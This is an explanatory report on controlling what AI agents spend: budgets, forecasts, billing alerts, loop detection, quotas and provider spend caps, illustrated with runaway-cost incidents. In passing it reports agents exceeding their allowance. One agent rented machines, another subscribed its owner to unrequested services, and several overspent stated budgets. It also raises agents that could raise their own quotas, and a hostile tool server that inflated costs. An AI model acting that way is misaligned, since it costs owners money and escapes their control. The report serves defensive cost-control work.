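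Refunds also depend on an accurate usage report from the provider. Reports can be incomplete, such as when a program cancels an answer partway through. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the real usage, and two-thirds of sessions went over budget. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session went over, by an average of 138% of the budget. Correcting the record against true billing figures every three calls cut the average excess to 23%. However, billing data can arrive a day late, and by then a fast agent may have made thousands of calls.

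Khan tested budgets between a twentieth of a cent and 20 cents, mostly on retry loops. The arithmetic is the same for larger amounts, so there is no obvious reason a $50 budget would fail where a two-cent budget held. But his budget works only within one running program. A company with agents on many servers would need a shared service, which he outlines but hasn't evaluated. Like any limit on model calls alone, his budget also wouldn't have covered the machines that the DN42 agent rented.

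### Contracts between agents

Ye and Tan give each agent a "contract" that sets limits on tokens, time, tool calls and other resources. An agent that delegates work must divide its own budget among its sub-agents, and whatever they don't use goes back into a shared pool.

In one experiment, an agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and a second agent reviewed it. The pair used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem with a contract and 34,606 without one. They solved 37 problems with the contract and 42 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

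Enforcing the token budget can't explain this 90% saving, because the budget was 50,000 tokens per problem and the results vary too little for even one run to have reached it. The pair with the contract was also limited to three rounds of revision instead of six, and its prompts included the remaining budget. Either difference could have produced the saving, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

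The limits seem to have mattered more in a small test on crisis announcements. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its work and never submitted anything, while the version with a contract finished the task.

In another experiment, teams of three agents researched 50 topics. Ye and Tan report that the agents' shares never added up to more than the total budget, but one agent with a share of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the program stopped it. The program can count a call's tokens only after the call ends, so Ye and Tan acknowledge that a contract can't prevent a single large call from exceeding the budget.

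### Telling a model its budget

A hard limit may stop an agent halfway through useful work. An agent that understood its budget could plan for the limit, for example by skipping an optional search.

Telling an agent its budget doesn't reliably keep it from overspending. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 mini exceeded its budget in 32.8% of tasks even when the prompt included feedback on costs. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), Lamb, Golinski and colleagues told agents their total and remaining budget at every turn, but a small Qwen3.5 model with no extra training stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its attempts. Both models are much weaker than the best current ones, which may do better.

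*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) supplements the running balance with advice on how to use tools at different budget levels. According to Lamb and colleagues, such reports can help large models make better use of a bigger budget when combined with planning and checking. However, *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), a test in which every action has a price, notes that an agent that always picks the cheapest tool may get the answer wrong.

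Lamb and colleagues then trained models with penalties for overspending. This greatly improved compliance with the budget, but no method made it perfect. A strict penalty that treated any overspending as worse than failing within the budget generally produced the best compliance. It also led to fewer successes within the budget than some milder penalties, perhaps because the agents became too hesitant near the limit.

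Agents trained to work within a step budget also learned to make more tool calls per step. With a budget of ten steps, they made about 1.9 calls per step, while an agent trained only to succeed made about one. This was sensible, because the prompt encouraged them to combine calls. But if the tools charge per call, a step limit would control the cost less tightly than the agent's owner expects.

### Predicting the bill

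Choosing a budget is easier if someone can predict what a task will cost. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models inspect 500 programming problems and estimate how many tokens they would need to solve each one. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and all eight models tended to underestimate. Two older Claude models spent more than twice as much on predicting as on doing the task.

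Spending limits are hard to set partly because the same task can cost very different amounts from one run to the next. The most expensive of four attempts at a task typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. A budget just above the average would therefore stop some normal runs.

However, those expensive runs may not be worth much. Success rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest and then levelled off, and the most expensive attempts involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. A spending limit that stopped them early might lose few solutions, although Bai and colleagues didn't test one.

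Models also struggle to judge the cost of a task once they have started it. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded runs by five models on four kinds of task, then replayed them and asked each model at every turn how much more it would need. On every kind of task, all the models underestimated more often than they overestimated. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

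Although these judgements were poor, stopping a run as soon as the model judged the task impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings don't account for the tokens needed to prompt the model for a judgement at every turn, which could be considerable when the history is long.

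*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) avoids that expense by using a small statistical model outside the agent to forecast token use and update the forecast during the run. For GPT-5.4 on programming tasks, the forecast's average error fell from 144,000 tokens at the start to 80,000 during the run, partly because there was less left to predict. In replays of recorded runs, budgets based on these forecasts reduced token use by 21.3% compared with a fixed budget, while the same share of runs finished. An error of 80,000 tokens is 24 cents at the example price, so the forecast could help decide when to warn a user that a task is becoming expensive, but it isn't precise enough to replace a hard limit.

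### Tools that inflate the cost

Forecasts based on normal runs may be useless if someone is trying to make the agent spend more. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hostile tool server increased the cost of a query by up to 658 times in tests on six models. *OverServe* (2026) reports an increase of 8.4 times in each of two runs.

At 658 times the normal cost, a service that handles 1,000 one-cent queries a day would pay $6,580 instead of $10. A budget of ten cents per query would limit the daily bill to $100, whatever caused the extra calls, as long as the estimates were high enough. Khan warns that an attacker could write inputs that make his estimates too low, so he doesn't consider his design a defense against attacks.

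## Alerts and late billing data: controls that act after the money is spent

Developers have to build a pre-call check into each agent's program. Many owners rely instead on cloud providers' alerts. These alerts mostly depend on billing data, so they arrive when the customer already owes the money. How much an alert can save depends on how fast the agent spends and whether anyone responds.

### From a model call to an email

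Suppose an agent sends 50,000 tokens to a Claude model through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for calling AI models. Bedrock records the number of tokens, the time and the customer's account. Later, AWS's billing system multiplies the number of tokens by the price per token and adds 15 cents to the customer's cost data. AWS Budgets adds up the charges a few times a day and emails the owner if the total has passed a threshold. The owner then has to read the email, find the agent and stop it.

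Google Cloud works in much the same way. The two companies document these delays:

| Step | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| The cost appears in billing data | Up to 24 hours after use | Typically within a day, sometimes later |
| The provider updates the budget | Up to three times a day, usually 8–12 hours apart | Several times a day |
| The provider looks for unusual spending | About three times a day | The next day, or 20–40 minutes after use for some AI services |
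| The provider emails the owner | Once per budget period for each alert on actual spending | When spending passes a threshold |

AWS warns that costs may pass the alert threshold before it can notify the customer. Google's documentation has a similar warning. A reply in the forum thread *How to trigger GCP budget alerts on daily basis* quotes it to a customer who wanted real-time alerts.

Suppose the thumbnail function starts triggering itself at 6 pm on a Friday, just after a budget update, and soon reaches its quota, at which point it costs $61 an hour. If the next update comes 8–12 hours later and includes the evening's charges, the function has cost $490–$730 by the time AWS sends the email. If the charges take 24 hours to appear, it has cost about $1,460. If nobody reads the email until 9 am on Monday, the total is over $3,800, most of it spent after AWS sent the email.

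The owner may not get an email at all. AWS sends an alert on actual spending only once per budget period, according to its advice on budgets. If ordinary use passes a monthly threshold on the 10th, a loop that starts on the 15th won't set off that alert again. Alerts on forecast spending can repeat, but AWS needs about five weeks of usage data to make a forecast.

A daily budget resets each day, so it is better for catching runaway loops. However, AWS compares it with the previous full day's spending, because billing data arrives too infrequently to judge the current day. A loop that starts just after midnight can therefore run for a whole day before AWS checks it.

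Customers can also attach an automatic action to a budget, such as stopping machines, but the action still waits for billing data, and autoscaling can undo it. AWS warns that if a budget action stops a machine in an autoscaling group, the group restarts the machine or launches a new one. The customer needs a second action that removes the group's permission to do so.

### Alerts that came late or not at all

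In the forum post *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, Lyahn Wang, a student, describes training a language model on the couple's chat history as a birthday surprise. Wang set a £5 budget alert on Google Cloud before starting the job, and expected it to cost $150–$200, which $300 of free credits would have covered. The job ran overnight for about four hours and cost £11,550 ($15,500). Wang found out the next morning from an email about a billing problem, several hours before the budget alert arrived.

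If the charges built up evenly, the job passed £5 after six seconds and used up the free credits in less than five minutes. An alert based on next-day billing data could not have caught it in time, and Wang might have slept through even a prompt email. The job was a single planned run, so it doesn't seem to have been a runaway. Wang had underestimated its price by a factor of about 80 to 100, so a reliable quote beforehand would have helped more than any alert.

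In another case, the newsletter Last Week in AWS reported in May 2026 on a surprise bill of about $30,000 for using Claude through Bedrock. AWS's Cost Anomaly Detection service learns a customer's usual spending and sends a warning when costs depart from it. But Claude charges went through AWS Marketplace, where other companies sell their products, and the service didn't cover those charges. Promotional credits also paid for the use for weeks, so the customer saw no invoice.

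AWS documented the gap and advised customers to set a budget for these charges instead. Customers who had not read the documentation could reasonably assume that a detector for unusual AWS costs covered everything on their AWS bill. On 19 August 2026, AWS (2026) extended the detector to Claude and other companies' models on Bedrock, with no setup required.

The detector still needs ten days of past use before it can flag spending on a newly subscribed service. An agent that chooses what to buy could therefore spend on a new service for ten days before the detector could flag it. Posta's agent, for example, signed him up for AWS services he hadn't requested.

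Owners can track what their usage would cost without credits. AWS lets customers leave credits out of a budget, and Google's anomaly detection already excludes promotional credits.

The three-person agency that lost $14,000 to thieves in a day found out from its card, according to InfoQ, which doesn't say whether the agency had set any alerts. The agency had expected its chatbot to cost less than $100. In 2025, AWS had removed a setting that kept models off until the customer enabled them, so the stolen keys worked for every model. A budget email sent after 8–12 hours would have arrived when the bill was $4,700–$7,000 if the thieves spent evenly over the day, but too late to save anything if they spent it all in the first few hours.

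Such thefts can be very fast because, as InfoQ points out, a thief can resell model calls immediately. Someone who steals cloud keys to mine cryptocurrency first has to set up machines and avoid detection.

### Is late billing data to blame?

InfoQ attributes bills like these to alerts that lag about a day behind the spending. This explanation fits its two main examples, the agency and the DN42 agent, because each ran up its bill in about a day. Cases that lasted longer are a better test of whether the delay is the main problem in general.

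Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, describes how thieves spent two days calling Google's Gemini models with a key stolen from a team of three developers in Mexico. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a three-week incident in which an attacker found an agent that a researcher had accidentally left open to the internet and asked it for its key. The attacker then used about $600,000 worth of model calls, but METR didn't have to pay because the model's developer had given it the credits for free.

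The table estimates how much each case would have cost if a signal had arrived after one day or after 30 minutes. It assumes that spending was steady and that someone stopped it as soon as the signal arrived.

| Case | Duration | Actual cost | Cost with a one-day signal | Cost with a 30-minute signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | Under an hour | $50,000 | $50,000 | Over $25,000 |
| Wang's training job | 4 hours | $15,500 | $15,500 | $1,900 |
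| Agency's stolen keys | 1 day | $14,000 | $14,000 | $290 |
| Milkie Way | 1 day | $72,000 | $72,000 | $1,500 |
| Mexican team's stolen key | 2 days | $82,000 | $41,000 | $850 |
| GetOnStack's agents | 11 days | $47,000 | $4,300 | $89 |
| DataChef | 16 days | $14,000 | $875 | $18 |
| METR's stolen key | 3 weeks | $600,000 | $28,600 | $600 |
| Amazon's matching job | 5 months | $1.8 million | $12,000 | $250 |

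A one-day delay would have been too long in the first four cases, but it accounts for less than a tenth of the cost in the last four. GetOnStack's main failure was that nobody was watching. Its published figures are inconsistent, but under any version of them, a daily alert that someone read would have saved most of the money.

METR gives several reasons for missing the theft. Its staff often run very large tests, so heavy use looked normal. They were also used to seeing rate-limit errors, many of them spurious, and their dashboard didn't show rate-limited requests to everyone. METR had no bill to worry about because the credits were free, and it couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key. Faster billing data would have solved none of these problems. METR has since added spend alerts where it can and worked to remove alerts that were only noise.

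In the Amazon case, The Next Web points to the monthly invoice, which arrives long after the mistake. But at least four month-ends pass in five months, so the cost must have been in the records for most of that time.

Late data also hides whether a fix has worked. Tom's Hardware mentions a customer in Japan whose bill rose from $44,000 to $128,000 after they had paused the service. Either the pause failed or old charges were still arriving, as probably happened at Milkie Way. A customer in that position can't tell from the billing page whether to keep looking for the source of the charges.

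An alarm can also detect a problem without alerting anyone. On 16 July 2026, a faulty update at AWS disrupted the unit-conversion data its billing system uses to price customers' usage, and some customers saw estimates of over a quadrillion dollars. According to The Stack (2026), AWS's alarm detected the problem after eight minutes but neither stopped the calculation nor alerted an engineer. AWS's engineers heard about it from customers four and a half hours later.

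The same fault triggered false budget and anomaly alerts for customers. A quadrillion-dollar estimate is obviously wrong, but some customers saw plausible increases. If their budgets had been connected to an automatic shutdown, the false data might have stopped services that were working normally. This is a reason to try automatic shutdown on a test project before using it on a service that customers depend on.

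### Alerts on actions

An owner can also watch what an agent does instead of what it costs. AWS's CloudTrail log records requests, such as those to start a machine. Entries don't depend on pricing, and AWS says they typically appear within five minutes.

Sam Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured how long CloudTrail entries took to arrive, using a week of data from his security company's own accounts. The average was about two and a half minutes, and 99% arrived within slightly more than five. Fewer than one in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, although the slowest took over 16 hours for no reason he could find. In a region with little activity, nearly every entry took five minutes, apparently because AWS collects entries for that long before delivering them. If an agent started a machine in a region its owner never uses, the log entry would therefore arrive slightly later,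 but still long before the cost appeared in the billing data.

Tobias Schmidt, the consultant InfoQ quotes, recommends an alert whenever someone starts a large machine. The DN42 agent spent an average of about $270 an hour. At that rate, it would have spent about $23 before a warning sent after five minutes. InfoQ also suggests an alert whenever someone creates a stack, which would have revealed each repeated deployment.

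Emailing the owner about every event works well for rare actions, such as starting a 48-processor machine, which a small project might do once a year. But an agent calls a model all day, and nobody would read an email about every call. The owner needs an alarm on the number of calls per minute, set high enough that normal use doesn't trigger it. AWS offers an optional feature, CloudTrail Insights, that measures the usual number of requests and flags unusual activity. AWS gives the example of a changed script that starts repeating itself, which owners often don't notice until the month-end bill.

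CloudTrail has gaps too. By default it doesn't record individual runs of Lambda functions, and AWS charges extra to include them. A standard setup would therefore miss the self-triggering thumbnail function, so its owner would need a separate alarm on the number of runs.

Call counts can also be misleading because each call may become more expensive, as GetOnStack's did. Action alerts are therefore most useful alongside a cost alert, especially for agents whose calls vary widely in price.

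### Alerts on estimated costs

Google has tried to speed up cost alerts by estimating the cost before it finishes calculating the bill. It introduced "early anomalies" on 24 July 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Billing release notes*. The system learns a project's normal daily spending on each AI service and flags unusual amounts. Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies* gives an expected delay of 20–40 minutes after use. By default, billing administrators get an email about each anomaly, listing the three items that contributed most to the cost.

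By the time an alert arrived after 20–40 minutes, an agent like GetOnStack's, spending $178 an hour, would have spent $59–$119. An agent like the accounting agent, spending $50,000 an hour, would have spent $17,000–$33,000.

Customers can't set the threshold for these alerts, so Wang could not have asked Google for a warning at £5. A first-time user's project may also have too little history for Google to tell what spending is normal. Customers who choose a daily summary instead of individual emails lose most of the alerts' speed.

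The feature covers only some services. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) lists Cloud Run, Cloud Run functions and Google's two main services for calling AI models. The feature might have caught the sudden rise in Milkie Way's Cloud Run copies, but not the database reads that made up nearly all of the bill. An alert about a few hundred dollars of computing could have made the problem look much smaller than it was.

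Ordinary budget alerts don't necessarily take a day at other providers. Huawei Cloud's *How Often Is a Budget Updated?* (2024) states that costs are updated in nearly real time and budgets every hour. So a long delay isn't inevitable, though calculating discounts and final prices across hundreds of services may take longer than producing a rough total.

### Refunds as a backstop

When an alert fails, customers often ask the provider to forgive the bill. Google waived Milkie Way's entire bill, and Netlify did the same for the owner of the static site. Google reduced Wang's bill by 75%, and AWS reduced the DN42 operator's by 71%. The Mexican team said Google had offered them nothing, and Davies was still waiting for a meeting with Google's managers when Tom's Hardware wrote about his case.

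These outcomes follow no obvious rule. The Mexican developers were apparently victims of theft, whereas the DN42 operator had given an agent full access to an AWS account, yet only the operator got a reduction. Publicity doesn't guarantee one either. Wang's story reached 1.2 million views on social media in two days, but Google's support staff said their decision was final. These public cases don't show how often such bills occur or how often providers forgive them.

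A partial refund can still leave customers with a debt they can't pay. After the reduction, Wang still owed £2,887.72, equal to 16 months of disposable income. Even a full waiver can come too late to prevent other harm, such as the suspension of Milkie Way's projects.

Owners therefore can't treat refunds as a spending control. A refund doesn't stop the agent, and only after the loss does the provider decide whether to grant one. It also covers only the provider's charges. Even if the financial company had recovered its entire $50,000, it would still have had to deal with the live transactions its accounting agent disrupted.

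## Loop detection, quotas and spend caps: controls that stop the spending

Alerts and refunds leave a runaway process running. Other controls can stop it by counting its rounds, refusing its requests, or blocking further use once it has spent a set amount. Many of the spend caps appeared only in 2026, and AWS was still adding more in December.

### Stopping a loop after 16 rounds

The loop detector that AWS introduced in July 2023 counts how often one event has led back to the same function. *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions* (Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande) gives the example of a function that takes an order from a queue and mistakenly puts the processed order back in the same queue. The order carries a hidden label, which AWS calls its lineage, such as "43e12f0f:5". The part before the colon identifies the function, and the 5 means that the function has run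 five times because of the same original event. The count goes up by one each time the function sends the order on, and after 16 runs AWS refuses the next one.

The detector is free and on by default. At the thumbnail function's price, a chain of 16 runs costs about 0.03 cents. The warning email can take hours to arrive, but AWS updates its count of refused runs immediately, so an owner can get a faster warning by setting an alarm on that count.

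At first the detector covered only AWS's message services SQS and SNS, and functions that call each other directly. It now also covers S3 and custom event channels in EventBridge, so it would stop the misplaced thumbnails. It might also stop a loop like DataChef's, but that system used Step Functions too, which isn't on AWS's list, so the count might be lost partway through the loop. AWS can't detect a loop that passes through its DynamoDB database, or one in which the function uses programming tools too old to update the label.

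Loop detection doesn't count ordinary retries either. When Telegram resent its message after each timeout, every attempt came from outside AWS and would have looked like a new event.

The detector also limits the length of each chain but not the number of chains. If each run triggers two more, every branch carries its own count, and the function runs 65,535 times before all the branches reach 16. That costs only about $1.11. If each run triggers three more, there are 21.5 million runs, which take six hours at the default quota and cost $363. With ten new runs each time, the branches would need about 35,000 years to finish, so the quota would be the only effective limit. Milkie Way's scraper spread this way through pages with many links.

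AWS also sometimes stops work that isn't part of a loop. When a function takes several messages at once, AWS uses the highest count among them and drops the whole batch if that count exceeds 16. The dropped messages go to a holding queue if the developer has set one up.

Puthran and colleagues show the detector stopping a loop in a sample program, but give no figures for customers' loops.

### What to count in an agent

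Every message between agents could carry a similar label, with a code for the user's original request and a count of the messages so far. If GetOnStack's two agents sent a message every ten seconds, the count would have reached 16 in less than three minutes.

However, the same limit would stop most useful coding agents. The typical run in Besanson's logs took 61 turns, and there is no normal length to base a higher limit on.

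Counting the length of a chain would also miss an agent that starts many tasks itself. If Codex started its 826 child tasks directly, each was only one step from the user's request. A detector would have to add up all the work that one request causes, including work by sub-agents. If it adds up the cost of that work, it becomes a budget for the whole request.

Another approach, recommended in CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Budget Caps* (2026), is a guard that blocks a call if the agent recently called the same tool with the same arguments (the details it passes to the tool). This catches an agent that keeps searching for "Louvre opening hours", but not one that rephrases the search as "When can I visit the Louvre?" CodeReport Global therefore also recommends limiting the number of calls, the running time and the spending.

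Comparing the wording more loosely doesn't solve the problem. An agent researching twenty museums needs to search for both "Louvre opening hours" and "Prado opening hours", even though the wording is very similar. The two questions about the Louvre look less alike, but asking both is a waste. Even a program that compared meanings would have to check whether the earlier search had answered the question.

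An agent may also have a good reason to repeat a call exactly, such as checking on a long job until it finishes. The developer can exempt the status-check tool from the guard, but then the agent could get stuck checking a job that will never finish.

In *The token wallet that refilled itself*, Churchill (2026) describes how his company uses several models to check samples of a running job and judge whether it is getting closer to an answer. If they decide it isn't, the program stops the job. This could catch an agent that rewords its requests, but Churchill doesn't report how often the models miss a loop or stop useful work. The models that Lin and colleagues tested were too optimistic about their own failing runs, though a separate judge may do better. Churchill also gives every job a hard token budget, which limits the loss if the judges are wrong.

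### Limits on what an agent can use

A quota can stop a looping function. Puthran and colleagues advise the owner to set the function's limit on simultaneous copies to zero, so that AWS refuses all further runs while the owner looks for the fault.

AWS's default quota applies separately in each region, so an agent that could create functions in ten regions could spend $607 an hour without exceeding any region's quota. Convective's *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit* therefore recommends blocking unused regions. It also recommends separate accounts for separate work and rules that automatically stop temporary machines.

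A policy that blocks expensive machines can cover an entire AWS account. It overrides the permissions inside the account, so it works even on an agent with full access, like the one that scanned DN42.

A policy that restricts an agent to cheap machines doesn't limit how many the agent rents, so it works best with a quota. If an agent can rent only $5-a-month servers, and no more than ten of them, the servers can't cost more than $50 a month.

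Owners can restrict access to models in much the same way. OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* explains how to limit a project's requests and tokens for a particular model. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, an access key can also have its own monthly spending limit. Kelly (2026) reports in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* that AWS's new Bedrock Gateway lets administrators choose which models each group of users can call and how many dollars it can spend. Such a restriction would have limited what thieves could spend with the three-person agency's stolen keys.

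Anthropic documents a gateway that can set spending limits over different periods. In its example, every developer can spend up to $500 a month, and contractors are also limited to $100 a day. A daily limit keeps a runaway agent from using up a whole month's allowance overnight.

These limits are unreliable if the agent can change them. An agent with its owner's full credentials may be able to raise its own quota or remove a policy. On 1 December 2026, AWS previewed Greenlight, a service that keeps agents within rules written by the company. Faisal (2026), in *AWS re:Invent*, says agents can't change these rules. Owners can get some of the same protection by denying agents permission to change quotas, policies and billing settings.

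### Google's caps on individual services

Before Google offered spend caps, many large customers built their own. McMullin and Gupta (2026), in *Next-gen FinOps for the AI era*, mention customers who stopped spending by removing their payment method. That can cause a lot of damage, as Milkie Way found when a failed payment suspended all of its projects.

Google's caps pause a service without deleting anything. Google began testing them privately in April 2026 and opened them to the public on 28 July. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reported in November that the caps had left preview.

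Each cap applies to one service in one project for a calendar month. Only four services can be capped: the Gemini API, Google's Agent Platform, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. An agent that runs on Cloud Run and calls Gemini therefore needs two caps, and its owner can owe the sum of both, plus anything the agent spends on services with no cap.

A cap on one service can also limit spending on another. Milkie Way's scraper ran on Cloud Run, but 97% of the bill came from database reads and about $2,400 from everything else. If that $2,400 was all for Cloud Run and the two costs rose in proportion, a $7 cap on Cloud Run would have triggered when the total bill was about $210. The scraper's copies would then have stopped running and reading from the database.

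Google Cloud generally enforces a cap using estimated costs, because it can calculate them faster than final costs. The estimates use list prices and leave out discounts and credits, so a customer with $300 in free credits and a $50 cap would lose access after using $50 worth of the service, before owing anything.

When a cap takes effect, Google refuses new requests but finishes those already in progress. Finishing an ordinary model call adds a few cents. But according to Ryan_L's logs, one Gemini call ran for more than 37 hours, and a cap might not have ended it. Storage and other continuing services also keep adding charges. Google bills the customer for any spending above the cap and suggests setting the cap slightly below the customer's real limit.

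The owner can lift a cap to restart the service, but the cap then won't trigger again that month unless the owner also raises the amount. Suppose a loop reaches a $50 cap, and its owner fixes the wrong bug and lifts the cap without raising the amount. The loop starts again, with no cap for the rest of the month. Google doesn't allow changes to the amount while a cap is blocking a service, so the owner has to lift the cap first and then remember to raise the amount.

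If the owner does nothing, Google lifts the block at the start of the next month. This suits a service that had a busy month, but it can also restart a faulty one. A loop that reaches its cap on the 30th could use up two monthly budgets within a few days. According to Nambi, a block during the July preview stayed in place until someone lifted it.

### AWS's limit on a whole project

AWS announced its spend limits on 16 September 2026. They cover an entire project instead of one service, which suits an agent that can choose among many services. But AWS still offers them to only a limited number of customers. On 4 December, Convective was still telling customers that AWS doesn't sell a hard spending limit, and in practice that remains true for many of them.

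The lowest limit a customer can set is $20 or AWS's conservative estimate of the customer's likely spending, whichever is higher. AWS considers the previous month in its estimate, so high spending in that month can become the minimum. A runaway may therefore raise the lowest limit available to a customer who sets one afterward.

Customers can also turn on three measures that act before the project reaches its limit:

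| Time before AWS expects the project to reach its limit | What AWS does |
|---|---|
| About 7 days | Stops new resources from starting |
| About 5 days | Pauses idle machines and databases |
| About 4 days | Pauses the resources that cost the most |

These measures work best against slow, steady spending. Pudwell's customer was losing about $30 a day to its log cleaner. With a $300 limit and no other costs, the project would have reached it after ten days. AWS would have stopped new resources after about three days and the log cleaner itself after about six, when it had cost $180.

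"Pausing" can be drastic. If a rented machine is among the biggest costs, AWS saves a copy of its disks and deletes the machine. If the customer has reserved Bedrock capacity for a custom-trained model, AWS deletes both, and the customer has to train the model again. A Lambda function is easier to restore, because AWS only disconnects the events that trigger it.

When spending reaches the limit, AWS stops everything in the project but keeps the data. The owner has to raise the limit to restart the project. If they take no action for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the data. This may not matter for an abandoned test, but someone who keeps their only copy in the project could lose work worth far more than the money the limit saved.

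### What a cap does to a one-hour burst

Suppose a process runs for an hour under a $20 limit. Nambi says that Google's caps on AI services act within minutes, so the table uses a ten-minute delay. The last column uses a one-day delay, which is plausible for a limit that relies on ordinary billing data.

| Process | Cost of the hour with no limit | Cost with a limit that acts after ten minutes | Cost with a limit that acts after a day |
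|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail function at its quota | $61 | $30 | $61 |
| GetOnStack's agents | $178 | $50 | $178 |
| Accounting agent | $50,000 | About $8,400 | $50,000 |

A ten-minute delay is acceptable for the function and for GetOnStack's agents, but it lets the accounting agent spend over 400 times its limit. A process that spends this quickly also needs a limit on its rate of spending or a check inside the program before each call.

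AWS doesn't specify how quickly its spend limits act. They are a type of AWS budget, and if they use the same slow data as budget alerts, a one-hour burst of spending could easily end before the pause takes effect. The optional measures wouldn't help either, because a quiet project would go from no expected overrun to far over its limit within the hour.

Even so, the customer might not have to pay the excess. AWS describes the limit as "the most you'll pay per month", and its instructions for restarting a paused project refer to "usage that was not charged". This suggests that AWS absorbs the excess at least until the customer restarts the project. If so, a slow AWS limit would protect the customer better than a fast Google cap that leaves the customer to pay for usage during the delay.

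AWS added a faster control for model calls on 1 December. Control Cloud's *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill* describes budgets that can block an account's use of Bedrock within minutes of reaching a daily, weekly or monthly amount. As at Google, the customer pays for whatever the account uses in those minutes. The block covers only Bedrock, and this billing tool's budgets for individual users only send notifications.

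### OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits

A company that buys model calls directly from OpenAI or Anthropic can set limits there too. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that a hard limit applies only if the customer turns it on, and that it can cover a whole organisation or one project. Once recorded spending reaches the limit, OpenAI refuses further requests, although a little extra use may get through before the refusals start. Access returns the next month or when someone raises the limit. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) described the same behaviour on 2 December, based on OpenAI's documentation.

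OpenAI's limits used to work differently. Willison (2024) welcomed a new monthly cap that rejected requests above the limit, because it let him publish a demonstration "without risk of accidental bankruptcy". Later, OpenAI offered only a soft budget. According to a description posted in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, requests would continue after the project passed its budget. In October 2025, ea016 warned other developers in *Tell HN* that the hard limits had disappeared some months before. A developer who set a cap in 2024 and didn't check it again could have had no protection a year later.

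Some users also report limits that failed. The forum thread *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing* describes a customer spending $1,800 on a project with a $1,000 cap. One person replied that hard limits hadn't worked for about a year, while another said they had worked until five days earlier. In *LangSmith continues making OpenAI API calls after OpenAI billing threshold is reached*, Bitcot_Kaushal reports going over a limit even after turning on hard enforcement. These short posts don't establish whether OpenAI or the customers made a mistake. An owner can test a limit cheaply by setting a very low one on a test project and checking whether calls are blocked once spending reaches it.

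Anthropic automatically caps most organisations' monthly spending. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the caps for its three standard tiers are $500, $1,000 and $200,000, and customers can set lower limits. Customers with individually agreed terms have no cap. An organisation can also divide its use into workspaces with separate limits, but only the organisation-wide limit covers all use. A limit on the default workspace may miss some, including agents that run on Anthropic's Managed Agents service.

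Anthropic's limits on use per minute are much too high to replace a spend cap. On the lowest standard tier, an organisation can send Claude Sonnet 5.5 two million uncached input tokens a minute and receive 400,000 output tokens. At example prices of $3 and $15 per million, using the full limit costs $720 an hour, which would reach the $500 cap in 42 minutes. On the highest standard tier, using the full limit costs $3,600 an hour and would take more than two days to reach the $200,000 cap.

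Customers pay for cached tokens, but these don't count towards the limits on input tokens. A thousand simultaneous runs like Alderson's would spend nearly $5,000 an hour on cache reads and make about 500 requests a minute. The request limit wouldn't stop them, because even the lowest standard tier allows 1,000 requests a minute for Claude Opus 5. The $500 monthly cap would stop them after about six minutes.

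Anthropic also limits how fast an organisation's use can grow from one minute to the next. This slows a sudden burst, but an organisation that always runs many agents has already built up a high allowance. The growth limit doesn't count cached tokens either.

A refused call can start a retry loop. When an organisation reaches its tier's cap, Anthropic returns the same general error code, 429, that it uses for too many requests in a minute. A program that treats the error as a brief overload may keep retrying until the next month. The refused calls presumably cost nothing, but the function or machine that makes them still costs money. Anthropic also includes a more specific code, which a program can use to recognise the cap and stop.

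### Prepaid credit and automatic refills

Prepaid credit is a simple alternative to a spend cap. The customer buys, say, $50 of credit, and the provider refuses further requests when it runs out. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* explains that retrying won't restore access and that the customer has to buy more credit. Requests already in progress may take the balance slightly below zero, as OpenAI acknowledges for one type of business account.

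The protection disappears if the provider automatically refills the balance from the customer's card. Lichtenberg (2026) interviewed Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*. Jenkins had set his balance to refill by $1,000 whenever it ran out. At dinner, he checked his usage and saw that a weekend of coding had cost him $1,000. He had no spending limit, though many of his staff have to ask for approval when they reach theirs.

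In Lichtenberg's account, Jenkins was directing the agent from his phone, even at dinner, and he partly blames himself for approving its suggestions until the project had gone in a direction he didn't want. Because he kept making decisions, this probably wasn't a runaway agent, although Churchill's retelling has it working through a quiet weekend while nobody watched.

Automatic refills would be just as dangerous with a real runaway agent. Churchill points out that they remove the one signal that would have stopped the agent, which is an empty balance. A $1,000 credit lasts about five and a half hours at GetOnStack's rate and 72 seconds at the accounting agent's rate. With automatic refills, the size of the balance affects only how often the provider charges the card.

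An account with no card attached avoids this problem. In 2026, AWS began offering free practice accounts that need no payment card and disappear after eight hours (Mitchell, 2026, *AWS Builder Centre expands with free sandbox workshops*). They are only for workshop exercises, but they show that a provider can let people experiment without risking a bill.

### Should caps be the default?

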